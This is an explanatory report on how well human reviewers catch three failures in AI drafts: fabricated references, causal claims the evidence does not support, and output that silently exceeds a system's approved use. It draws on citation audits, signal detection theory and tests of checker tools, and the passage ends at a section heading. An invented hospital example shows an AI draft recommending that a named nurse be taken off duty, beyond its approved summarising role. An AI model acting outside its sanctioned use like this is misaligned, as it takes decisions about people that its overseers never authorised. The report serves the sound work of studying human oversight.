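# Whether human reviewers catch specific failures in generative AI output, and how to test them

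## What does it mean for a reviewer to catch a failure in AI output?

Organisations that use generative AI to produce text, images or code commonly have a person, the reviewer, check each output before anyone relies on it. The reviewer can correct, reject or approve the output. This is one form of human oversight, which Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its risks call for action. Review works only if the reviewer notices when an output is wrong, and a reviewer who reliably notices one kind of fault may miss almost every instance of another.

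Suppose a hospital has approved an AI system only to summarise published research and the hospital's own survey results for nurse managers. The approval does not cover recommendations about individual staff. The paragraph below is written in the style of an AI draft. It is invented, as are the hospital, the survey and the article it cites.

> Long night shifts are associated with more medication errors (Harlow and Petrides, 2021, *Journal of Shift Nursing*, 14, 203–211). In our own staff survey last spring, nurses who napped in their breaks reported a third fewer errors than those who did not, which shows that napping prevents errors. Nurse 14, who reported four errors and no naps, should come off night duty until she passes a fitness assessment.

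The paragraph reads smoothly but has three faults. A manager who rereads it carefully will find at most the one about napping, and only because the draft mentions a survey. The article by Harlow and Petrides does not exist, which nobody can learn without searching outside the text. The claim that napping prevents errors rests on a questionnaire that the hospital sent out once. Nurses on quiet wards may have more chance to nap and fewer occasions for error, so the difference could appear even if naps did nothing. To see this, the manager has to compare the word "prevents" with how the hospital gathered its data. The advice about Nurse 14 may be sensible, but it is a fault because the hospital never approved the system to give it. The manager can know that only from a statement of what the system is for.

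### Three failures and the check each one needs

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) distinguish it from a citation with wrong bibliographic details and from a citation that misrepresents a real work. But *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for verifying references, uses a wider definition, counting a citation as a hallucination if no authoritative source matches all its essential details (title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year).

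The failure rate depends heavily on which definition is used. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). Of the 176 references, 35 (20%) were to works that did not exist, and another 64 were to real works but had some detail wrong. Together these make up 56%, although some of the wrong details, such as a page number, would not count as failures even under the wider definition. These rates are for one model, which newer ones have since replaced. The narrow definition is more useful for testing reviewers, because the wide one would give credit to someone who corrects publication years but lets invented articles through.

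Looking up a reference can take several searches. Linardon and colleagues first searched Google Scholar for the reference, then for its full list of authors, then for its title. If that failed, they repeated the search in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat, and finally went through the relevant volume and issue of the journal by hand and searched the publisher's website. They accepted a reference as real only if they found a publication that closely matched both its title and its authors.

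A hurried reviewer who only checks that the link works can miss a fabricated reference. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles. *HALLMARK* (2026), which sorts 14 types of faulty citation by the effort needed to detect them, includes a type that passes a DOI look-up and can be detected only by comparing the titles. A search can also miss a real work if the databases do not index its source. For this reason, *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models in orthodontics, reports "no record found" separately from fabrication. A reviewer who cannot find an old conference paper has grounds to query it, but should probably not call it fabricated.

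An unsupported causal claim is a statement that one thing causes another, made on evidence that shows only an association or shows no effect. The reference cited for it can be genuine and pass the look-up, so the reviewer also has to find out how the researchers got their result. The hospital only recorded who napped. If it had chosen who napped at random, the groups would have differed otherwise only by chance, and a clear difference in errors would have suggested that the naps were the cause. The claim could still be true, but the evidence cited doesn't support it. This check is harder to settle than a look-up because competent people disagree about how much a careful observational study can support.

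Intended use means the tasks, users, data and decisions for which an organisation specified and approved a system. Output exceeds the intended use when it performs a task outside those limits, and it does so silently when nothing in the output indicates this. This can happen even when every sentence is true and every reference is real. If the hospital never wrote down the system's intended use, or never gave the document to the manager reviewing the draft, even an alert manager has nothing to compare the draft with.

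### From knowing that AI errs to doing something about it

Reviewers are commonly described as "aware of the limitations of AI", but this does not specify whether they know about a type of failure, suspect it in a particular draft, identify it or act on it. The nurse manager may know, from a course or the news, that AI systems invent references, but she would know this even if the draft in front of her were faultless. She may also suspect this particular draft, perhaps because she has never heard of the journal. She identifies the fault when she searches for the article and establishes that it does not exist. She then has to act by striking the sentence out or sending the draft back. She can stop after any of these steps.

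Gaube and colleagues similarly separate monitoring from intervention. In their account, monitoring succeeds when overseers have access to the relevant cue, detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention then requires a feasible action and people with the authority, skill and willingness to take it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also separates knowledge of a risk, and of what would reduce it, from the power to change the outcome, the self-control to follow through and the intention to do so. This distinction matters in practice because a manager who recognises the invented article but has forty more drafts to clear before noon will gain little from another lesson on how language models work. Experiments are needed to test whether such lessons help reviewers who fail at an earlier step.

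Suspicion and identification are easy to confuse in a test, because both can lead a reviewer to reject a draft. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in an experiment that used language models, not people, as overseers. The models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's stated criteria. The researchers recorded a "right-reason hit" only when a model rejected a faulty recommendation and named the criterion it broke. The models named it for 98% of the faulty recommendations they rejected. Tests of human reviewers need the same rule. If the manager returns the nursing draft because the tone seems off, she has rejected a faulty text, but she would have rejected a sound one in the same tone, and the invented article may well remain after the rewrite.

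Reviewers miss some failures because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues quote a description of the output serving as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A manager who approves "napping prevents errors" with the questionnaire open beside her may be showing automation bias. One who approves the advice about Nurse 14 because nobody gave her the statement of intended use is not, since she had nothing that contradicted the draft. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of this tendency. This requirement again concerns awareness, the step furthest from a corrected draft.

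The label "AI" also does not produce the same deference in every case. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* reports a preregistered randomised experiment in which education experts revised deliberately wrong scores for identical pieces of student work. The researchers varied only whether the score was attributed to a person or an AI system and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating under the AI label than under the human label. When it was too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference. The comparison with a human label is needed to identify deference to AI, because a count of missed errors alone would also include those caused by ordinary inattention or by deference to any score already on the page.

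Telling whether a person or a machine wrote something is also a different skill from catching failures, though researchers measure both with the same statistics. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants judged whether their teammates were AI or human, and a hit meant correctly identifying an AI teammate. A reviewer of AI drafts already knows that a machine wrote all of them, so even a perfect ability to recognize machine prose would not help separate the sound drafts from the faulty ones.

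### Ability and readiness to flag

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that detecting errors reliably is crucial to effective oversight. They propose analysing this with signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. Researchers have applied the theory to people who check what an AI system has extracted from documents or other sources, as in the two online experiments in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*.

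The theory starts from four possible outcomes. An item either contains the failure or is clean, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it. Flagging a faulty item is a detection (a "hit" in much of the literature), and passing it is a miss. Flagging a clean item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct pass. Two numbers describe the whole performance, the detection rate among faulty items and the false alarm rate among clean ones, because the miss rate is one minus the first and the correct pass rate is one minus the second.

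Behind these rates the theory supposes an impression of wrongness that varies in strength from item to item. Faulty items make a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

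d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A positive c belongs to a reviewer who needs a good deal of suspicion before flagging, a negative c to one who flags readily. (The signs reverse in studies that count "accept" as the positive answer.)

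For example, reviewer A might catch 60% of faulty items and raise false alarms on 10% of clean ones, while reviewer B catches 90% but raises false alarms on 40%. Both have a d′ of about 1.53, calculated as 0.25 − (−1.28) for A and 1.28 − (−0.25) for B. The last two rows of the table apply these rates to a batch of 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 90% |
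| False alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| c | +0.51 | −0.51 |
| Faulty drafts flagged, of 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Clean drafts flagged, of 950 | 95 | 380 |

According to the theory, A and B are equally good at telling faulty drafts from clean ones, although B's higher detection rate makes B look far more able. A would get B's results by flagging drafts on weaker suspicion. B finds 15 more faults in the batch than A but also sends back 285 more sound drafts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a needless correction, which is for the organisation to judge. For a reviewer with a low d′, by contrast, moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms.

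The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal spread, which a single pair of rates cannot confirm. They also fail at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. The standard correction adds half a detection to the count and one item to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. If B flags 90% of faulty drafts but names the actual fault in only 60%, the right-reason rule lowers B's d′ from 1.53 to about 0.51.

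The idea of a graded impression may also not fit fabricated references well. It suits a reviewer who skims and goes by feel, but one who looks up the reference usually ends with something close to a yes or no. A low d′ may therefore mean that the reviewer seldom looked references up, and may be a poor measure of how perceptive they are. For exceeded intended use, the difficulty comes earlier, because nobody can sort the items into faulty and clean, or calculate a detection rate, until an organisation has fixed the intended use. Langer and colleagues, who count unfair output among the errors to detect, similarly point out that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness.

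Two experiments show that a single score can hide differences in how people make judgments, though neither had people checking drafts for faults. Benk and Miller gave 290 participants word puzzles in which they judged whether a set of words contained a given theme, with or without an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. But participants who received the system's recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Their criterion (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of the group without AI. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

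In the restaurant experiment, Chen and colleagues varied how much detail each recommendation included about how it had been checked. The language models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations whether that account was absent or detailed. But between those two conditions, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. A test with only faulty recommendations could not have shown this increase.

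## Do reviewers notice fabricated references?

Reviewers often let fabricated references through, but nobody seems to have measured how often. Most of the evidence comes from scientific publishing, where peer reviewers read manuscripts before acceptance and anyone can later check the references against public databases. Peer reviewers are an imperfect stand-in for the nurse manager in the previous section, because their main job is to judge the research and they may not know that an AI system wrote any of the text. But they are experts in the field, and many organisations can't expect that of the people who check their AI drafts.

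### Fabricated references in published papers

The largest audit of the biomedical literature appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. Topaz and colleagues collected 125.6 million references from about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical articles, covering January 2023 to February 2026. About 97.1 million references had a DOI or a PubMed number, and the researchers compared each of these with the record its identifier led to. When the two disagreed, they searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, then screened the remaining cases with software and by hand.

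Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. They put the precision of their method at 91%, so about one in eleven of those references may be real. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Badalova and Mayr (2026) summarise the trend in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*: about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

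Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many references were fabricated without identifying individual fakes. They took 111 million references from PubMed Central and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review). They searched two large databases by title instead of identifier, removed entries that were not academic works, repaired titles that the software had misread, and searched Google Scholar for whatever was left. Some references failed such searches even before ChatGPT was released. For example, *GhostCite* (2026) describes a 2022 security paper that cites a conference paper missing from the conference's complete proceedings. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the failure rate up to late 2022 as ordinary error and counted only the later excess as fabricated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21%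 of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Assuming that the trend continued to December, they estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives for 2025.

The results of these two audits differ widely. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. This is probably partly because Topaz and colleagues left out the 28.5 million references without an identifier. An invented article is more likely than a real one to be in that group because it has no PubMed number to add. The *Lancet* count is best read as a minimum. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured could also include some real sources that the databases don't cover, if authors cite more of those than they used to. Neither audit can show that a language model produced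 any particular fake, and Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and deliberate manipulation as possible causes.

Audits of computing conferences find higher rates. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They used software to select references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv and whose titles had no close match in the databases they searched. They then looked up the resulting 4,104 references, from 2,950 papers, by hand, moving on to the next paper as soon as they found one fake. They found a fake reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. They regard the total as a lower bound.

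The best-known count of fabricated references at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, comes from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting fabricated references and AI-written text. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, had people confirm what the software flagged, and reported 100 fabricated references. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives the number of affected papers as 51. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, counts 53 in GPTZero's own table and notes that 51 appears elsewhere on the same page. Both figures are about 1% of the papers scanned.

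*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two references that are likely fabricated. The researchers used their own software and got a higher count than the vendor, even though the vendor has an interest in a high count. Their definition includes real titles with substantially wrong author lists, which may explain some of the difference.

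### Why the audits give no detection rate

An audit of published papers counts only the fabricated references that reviewers missed. A detection rate also requires the number that they caught.

In their statement on fabricated references, the chairs of the 2026 ACL conference report that reviewers identified "many" non-existent references and that the conference rejected those submissions. Software and senior committee members then checked the accepted papers and found fabricated references in more than 100 of them. The chairs gave no figure for "many", so the share of affected papers that reviewers caught can't be calculated. It would be about a fifth of the affected papers found at either stage if reviewers caught 25, and about four fifths if they caught 400.

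Other cases include only the fabricated references that someone caught. One journal editor who checked references rejected 25% of about 100 submissions because of what the check found, but nobody knows how many fabricated references the editor missed. That rate is far higher than any the audits found in published papers. Journals may be rejecting many affected manuscripts, for this or other reasons, before anyone can count them, or this journal may just attract an unusual number.

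ICLR, another large AI conference, set up a separate check for fabricated references at its 2026 meeting. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR chairs, 2026) describes how software compared the references in each submission with several databases and a web search. Area chairs, who supervise the ordinary reviewers, went through the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked them all again. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) counts 647 submissions rejected for fabricated references, about 3% of the 19,525 valid submissions. The people who caught these references had been told which ones looked suspicious, so the rejections are little evidence of whether an unaided reviewer would have noticed.

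The only evidence on the same conference's unaided reviewers is a claim from GPTZero. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 submissions and reported an obvious fake reference in 50. They say each of the 50 had already been read by three to five reviewers, "most of whom missed the fake citation(s)". Some reviewers presumably did notice, but the company doesn't say how many, or how it established that most did not. It also doesn't explain how it chose the 300 submissions. Its rate of 17% is about five times what the conference's own check found, and it counted as fakes several real papers cited with the wrong authors.

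Zhao and colleagues make two comparisons that include both catches and misses. The first concerns arXiv, where moderators screen manuscripts before posting them. Using records of 30,981 rejected manuscripts, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references pass moderation, which means moderators stop about a fifth. But moderation isn't designed to check references, and many of the rejected manuscripts had other problems, so most of these rejections would probably not count as detections under the previous section's right-reason rule.

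The second comparison comes closest to measuring how often peer review catches fabricated references. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions that journals later published. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' fabricated references. If reviewers and editors were responsible for removing all the others, they caught 14.7%. The true detection rate could be lower, because authors also drop references while revising or discover the mistake themselves. It could also be higher, because the comparison would miss any manuscript that a journal rejected over a fake reference and that never reached PubMed Central. The comparison supports the claim that most fabricated references survive journal review, but it doesn't give a precise detection rate.

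Outside science, the evidence is mostly individual cases. Ansari mentions two. The consulting firm Deloitte refunded 98,000 Australian dollars over a report with fabricated citations, and a US government report on children's health needed corrections for the same reason. Somebody presumably reviewed both documents before release. But a case becomes news only when review has failed, so a collection of such cases would make any review process look ineffective.

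The audits show how seldom people catch fabricated references when checking references is a minor part of the job, or no part of it. How well reviewers catch them when asked to look is unknown. An experiment could measure this by planting fabricated references in a text and counting how many of them reviewers catch and how many real references they wrongly flag. No such experiment appears to have been published, though one could exist in a specialist journal outside computing.

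### Why fabricated references pass

Even obvious fabricated references can get past several expert reviewers. Ansari sorted the 100 that GPTZero found in NeurIPS papers by type and judged how hard each type is to detect. Sixty-six were complete inventions, which Ansari rates as easy to detect. One of these was by "John Smith and Jane Doe", and two others still contained unfilled placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname". A reviewer doesn't need to know machine learning to see that these are wrong. Most likely, either no reviewer read them, or any who did took the errors for slips not worth reporting.

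Fabricated references often look credible. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work in which fabricated citations always named real journals and were more likely than genuine ones to include a link (18% against 5%). Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated arXiv references were 22.2% less likely to match any real author, but when they did match, the authors had published 68.8% more papers than those listed on comparable real references. A reviewer who recognises a prominent name in the right field has a reason to read on without checking the reference.

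The text of a fabricated reference contains clues that it is fake, at least when language models supplied both the real and the fake references, as they did in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026). A simple statistical classifier that used only the text of the reference, and no database, gave the fake the higher suspicion score in 87.6% of pairs of one fake and one real reference. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, close to that of the two invented reviewers in the previous section. This suggests that the paper goes too far when it calls such references nearly indistinguishable from legitimate ones unless someone looks them up. The classifier's result doesn't show whether people can use these clues.

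Papers with fabricated references also tend to contain only a few of them. The median paper in the study by Sakai and colleagues had 39 references, and about two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious ones. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Since 2020, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references match nothing has risen by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match nothing has risen by 0.1 points. A reviewer who checks only a handful of references in such a paper will therefore often miss the fabricated ones.

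Sakai and colleagues argue that only reviewers who work very close to the topic are likely to notice a fake without searching, because they know which papers exist. For other reviewers, they consider manual detection "nearly infeasible" in the time available. They did not test this judgement, but it fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, who found markedly fewer fabricated references in the top tenth of journals by scientific impact and markedly more in the bottom tenth, with no steady trend between them. If better reviewers were the main protection, one would expect the rate to fall steadily as journal standing rises. The low rate in the top journals may also be partly due to who submits to them.

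The remaining explanation is that people rarely open citations. The best measurements of this are of ordinary readers. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi et al., 2020) found about one click on a reference for every 300 page views. Reviewers have more of a duty to check references than encyclopaedia readers do, so the figure only indicates what people do by default.

A citation can also affect readers who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed participants chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. An unnoticed fabricated reference may therefore make a claim more convincing to a reviewer who takes it as a sign that somebody has already checked the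 claim.

### How hard the different faults are to find

The effort needed to check a reference depends on which part of it is false. A wholly invented work is the easiest to detect because a search for its title normally finds nothing, but this check is becoming less dependable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues find a growing number of such entries that lead to no real publication. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fakes to an earlier preprint by other authors, who had cited the same non-existent paper and corrected the citation in a later version. A reviewer who searches for the title and sees that others have cited it may stop there. It is safe to accept a reference only after finding the work itself or a publisher's record of it.

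A reference to a real work with altered details is harder to detect because a search for the title succeeds. One ICLR submission in GPTZero's list, which reviewers rated 8 out of 10 on average, cited the real paper "Segment everything everywhere all at once" but got every author's name wrong. A reviewer has to compare the reference with the paper's record field by field to notice this. Ansari rates such mixtures of real and false details as hard to detect, and those in which a working identifier leads to a different paper as very hard. These ratings are one person's opinion, and no reviewers took part. Ansari also reports that all 100 fakes combined several kinds of fault, but the procedure gave each reference both a primary and a secondary category, which almost guaranteed that result.

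Altered details are also very common, even with models that can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three such models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full bibliographic entry. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. The models got 83.6% of individual fields right, and this accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones. A wrong page number or year is therefore weak evidence that a work is invented, and a reviewer who treats every such error as a fabrication will raise many false alarms.

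The hardest case to catch is a citation whose every detail is correct, to a real work that does not support the sentence citing it. Searching for the title or authors cannot expose this. Suppose Harlow and Petrides had really written their article on shift nursing but had studied only day shifts. The nurse manager would find the article at once but would have to read it to discover the problem. Zhao and colleagues think this fault is more common than invented titles and harder to detect. None of the large audits counts it, so their totals cover only the part of the problem that is easiest to check.

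### What automated checkers catch

Software can now do most of the searching. Checkers extract the references from a document, look each one up in several databases and flag any that don't match. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost at about four US cents per paper in one large scan. Badalova and Mayr tested five of these tools, including Russinovich and colleagues' own, on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found problems in 33. The rates and d′ values in the table follow from their counts.

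| Tool | Problem references flagged, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% | 1.86 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% | 1.60 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% | 1.44 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% | −0.06 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% | 0.69 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it also flagged half of the sound references. HalRef did no better than chance, perhaps because it was built for papers in the ACL format. The test is small, 26 of the 33 problems come from a single document, and "problem" here includes wrong titles, mismatched authors and faulty DOIs as well as invented works. With those limits, the results suggest that the better tools can find nearly all the problem references, but they leave a long list of flagged references for somebody to check.

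Easier tests have produced much better results. Li and colleagues report that their checker, CiteTracer, caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference submissions. That collection contains no sound references, so it can't show how often CiteTracer raises false alarms. Most of the fakes came from ICLR, where other software had flagged them first, so fakes that such software tends to miss would not have been included. CiteTracer did about as well on a second test that included genuine references, but the researchers had made the faulty ones by altering real entries.

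Artificial faults seem easier to find than natural ones. The benchmark *CiteAudit* contains both kinds, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that its checker was 97% accurate on the generated references and 90% accurate on those from real papers. For the language model GPT-5.2, the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes found with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 96% to 33%.

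People still have to decide which flags are right. Of the 2,950 papers that the software of Sakai and colleagues flagged, one in ten turned out to contain a fabricated reference. The number of flags in a paper helps a good deal here:

| Suspicious references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 61% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 100% |

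A single flag usually comes from a misread title or a gap in the database. At ICLR, for example, the software flagged papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) tries to separate such causes automatically by sorting unmatched references into those with a dead link, those that partly match a real work and so were probably misread, and those that match nothing. Only the last group is likely to be fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, leaves the decision to people and counts a reference as fabricated only after repeated manual searches fail.

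Conferences are adopting this division of labour. According to GPTZero, EMNLP will use the company's software to scan every bibliography and have senior committee members verify the flags. A paper may be rejected over one unverifiable reference, and its authors may be barred from submitting to the next two meetings. An uncorrected false alarm could therefore lead to authors being penalised for a real reference. ICLR had at least three people check each flagged paper and let authors appeal.

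In an organisation that reviews AI drafts, the same arrangement would give reviewers a short list of references to confirm instead of an open-ended search. It would not help them spot a real article that doesn't support the sentence citing it. The tools in the first table compare bibliographic details, and Zhao and colleagues say that reliable ways to detect misused sources are still being developed, so reviewers would still have to check for this themselves.

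## Do reviewers notice causal claims that the evidence does not support?

A draft can misuse a real source by citing an association as proof of a cause. Peer reviewers of medical manuscripts seem to miss most overstatements of this kind. But that evidence comes from human-written text, and most of it counts causal claims together with other faults, so it gives only a rough idea of how well reviewers would catch such claims in AI drafts.

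### Four ways to overstate a study

Suppose researchers followed 9,000 women aged 50 to 70 for ten years and came to this conclusion (the study and its result are invented):

> Women who drank coffee every day were less likely to develop liver disease than women who drank none. Differences in alcohol use may explain part of this result.

An AI system summarises the study for a health newsletter as "Coffee reduces the risk of liver disease." The researchers only recorded who drank coffee, so the result could be due to confounding, where a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If women who drink a lot of alcohol also tend to drink less coffee, the coffee drinkers will have healthier livers even if coffee has no effect on the liver.

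A summary of this study could go wrong in at least four ways:

| Form | How it might appear in the summary |
|---|---|
| Causal verb | "Coffee reduced liver disease in these women." |
| Advice that presupposes causation | "Women aged 50 to 70 should consider a daily cup of coffee." |
| Dropped qualifier | The summary gives the difference but omits the sentence about alcohol. |
| Claim widened to people not studied | "Adults who drink coffee are less likely to develop liver disease." |

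None of these contains the word "cause", so a reviewer can't find them by searching for it. Advice is especially easy to overlook because it may not even contain a causal verb. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from *The BMJ*, a general medical journal. Some abstracts described only an association and then recommended acting on it, for instance by "tackling all these risk factors". The term "risk factor" is also ambiguous. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (2025) found it in 59 of 66 articles. Some of the articles used it to mean a known cause or something to intervene on, and either use amounts to a causal claim.

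Some advice needs no causal claim. If women who drink no coffee develop liver disease more often, that alone could justify offering them a liver test. Telling them to start drinking coffee makes sense only if coffee protects the liver. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (2026) rated how strongly each of 300 statements from diabetes guidelines expressed causation, from 0 (a correlation only) to 3 (explicitly causal). It also rated how far the associated recommendation relied on causal evidence, again from 0 to 3, and compared the two ratings. A reviewer can check this less formally by asking whether the advice would still make sense if coffee had no effect on the liver.

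The last form in the table has a different fault, usually called overgeneralisation. The sentence about adults extends the result to men and younger women but still reports only an association. If a randomised trial had shown that coffee protects women over 50, "coffee protects adults from liver disease" would be justified as a causal claim but too broad. Overgeneralisation and unsupported causal claims often occur in the same sentence, as in the newsletter's version, and a test that doesn't separate them can't show which one a reviewer noticed.

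### How often language models overstate research

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Experts coded whether each text contained a "generalised conclusion", defined as one that described a whole category of people or things without a number or quantifier, was in the present tense, or recommended an action.

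Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first when the researchers only asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Source of the text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
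| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to generalise conclusions. The researchers also compared three models with the experts who summarise articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' for the same articles.

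Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This support is weaker than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count of 40 is practically the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41, which they treat as a significant increase. They tested the most recent of these models in March 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the rates may not hold for current models.

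These figures also measure overgeneralisation, and only some of the cases involve a causal claim. One abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes in a group of women. ChatGPT-4o changed this to "significantly lowers the risk", the same fault as in the coffee summary. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence on weight-loss surgery and cancer. The coders counted both as overgeneralisations, although the second summary is no more causal than its source.

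The category closest to causal overstatement is advice that the original did not give. In response to a simple request, the four older models added such advice in 19 of 800 summaries, or 2.4%, and removed advice in 30. When asked to avoid inaccuracies, two of these models added advice 17 times and removed it 13 times in 400 summaries. These counts are rough, because their table seems to repeat its overall totals by mistake in the rows for verb tense. Still, they give little reason to think that those models strongly tended to turn findings into recommendations. The high totals for LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o don't show how often the newer models did so.

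### Claims that were already too strong

A model can also accurately repeat a claim that was overstated in the original text. Peters and Chin-Yee would not have counted this as a fault, because they used the original text as their standard and did not judge whether its conclusions were justified.

Published studies often use causal language that their designs may not justify, and a model could repeat it. *Watch your language* (2022) found that causal language was common in observational veterinary studies. It also cites earlier work that found such language in 31% of observational studies of obesity and nutrition. In social work research, the figure was 60% of studies whose designs did not justify a firm causal conclusion. These rates depend on the researchers' view of when causal language is acceptable, which not everyone shares.

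News reports tend to contain even stronger causal claims. Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018) found strong causal language in 20% of the academic articles and 44% of the media articles they examined (*Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles shared in social media*). An AI draft based on press coverage may therefore contain a stronger claim than one based on the papers, even if the model adds nothing.

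If the model changed "was associated with" to "reduces", the reviewer can catch the change by comparing the summary with the abstract. If the researchers wrote "reduces" in their own abstract, the summary will match it. The reviewer then has to find out how the researchers did the study, as with the nurses' questionnaire on napping, and decide whether that design can support a causal claim.

### What peer reviewers catch

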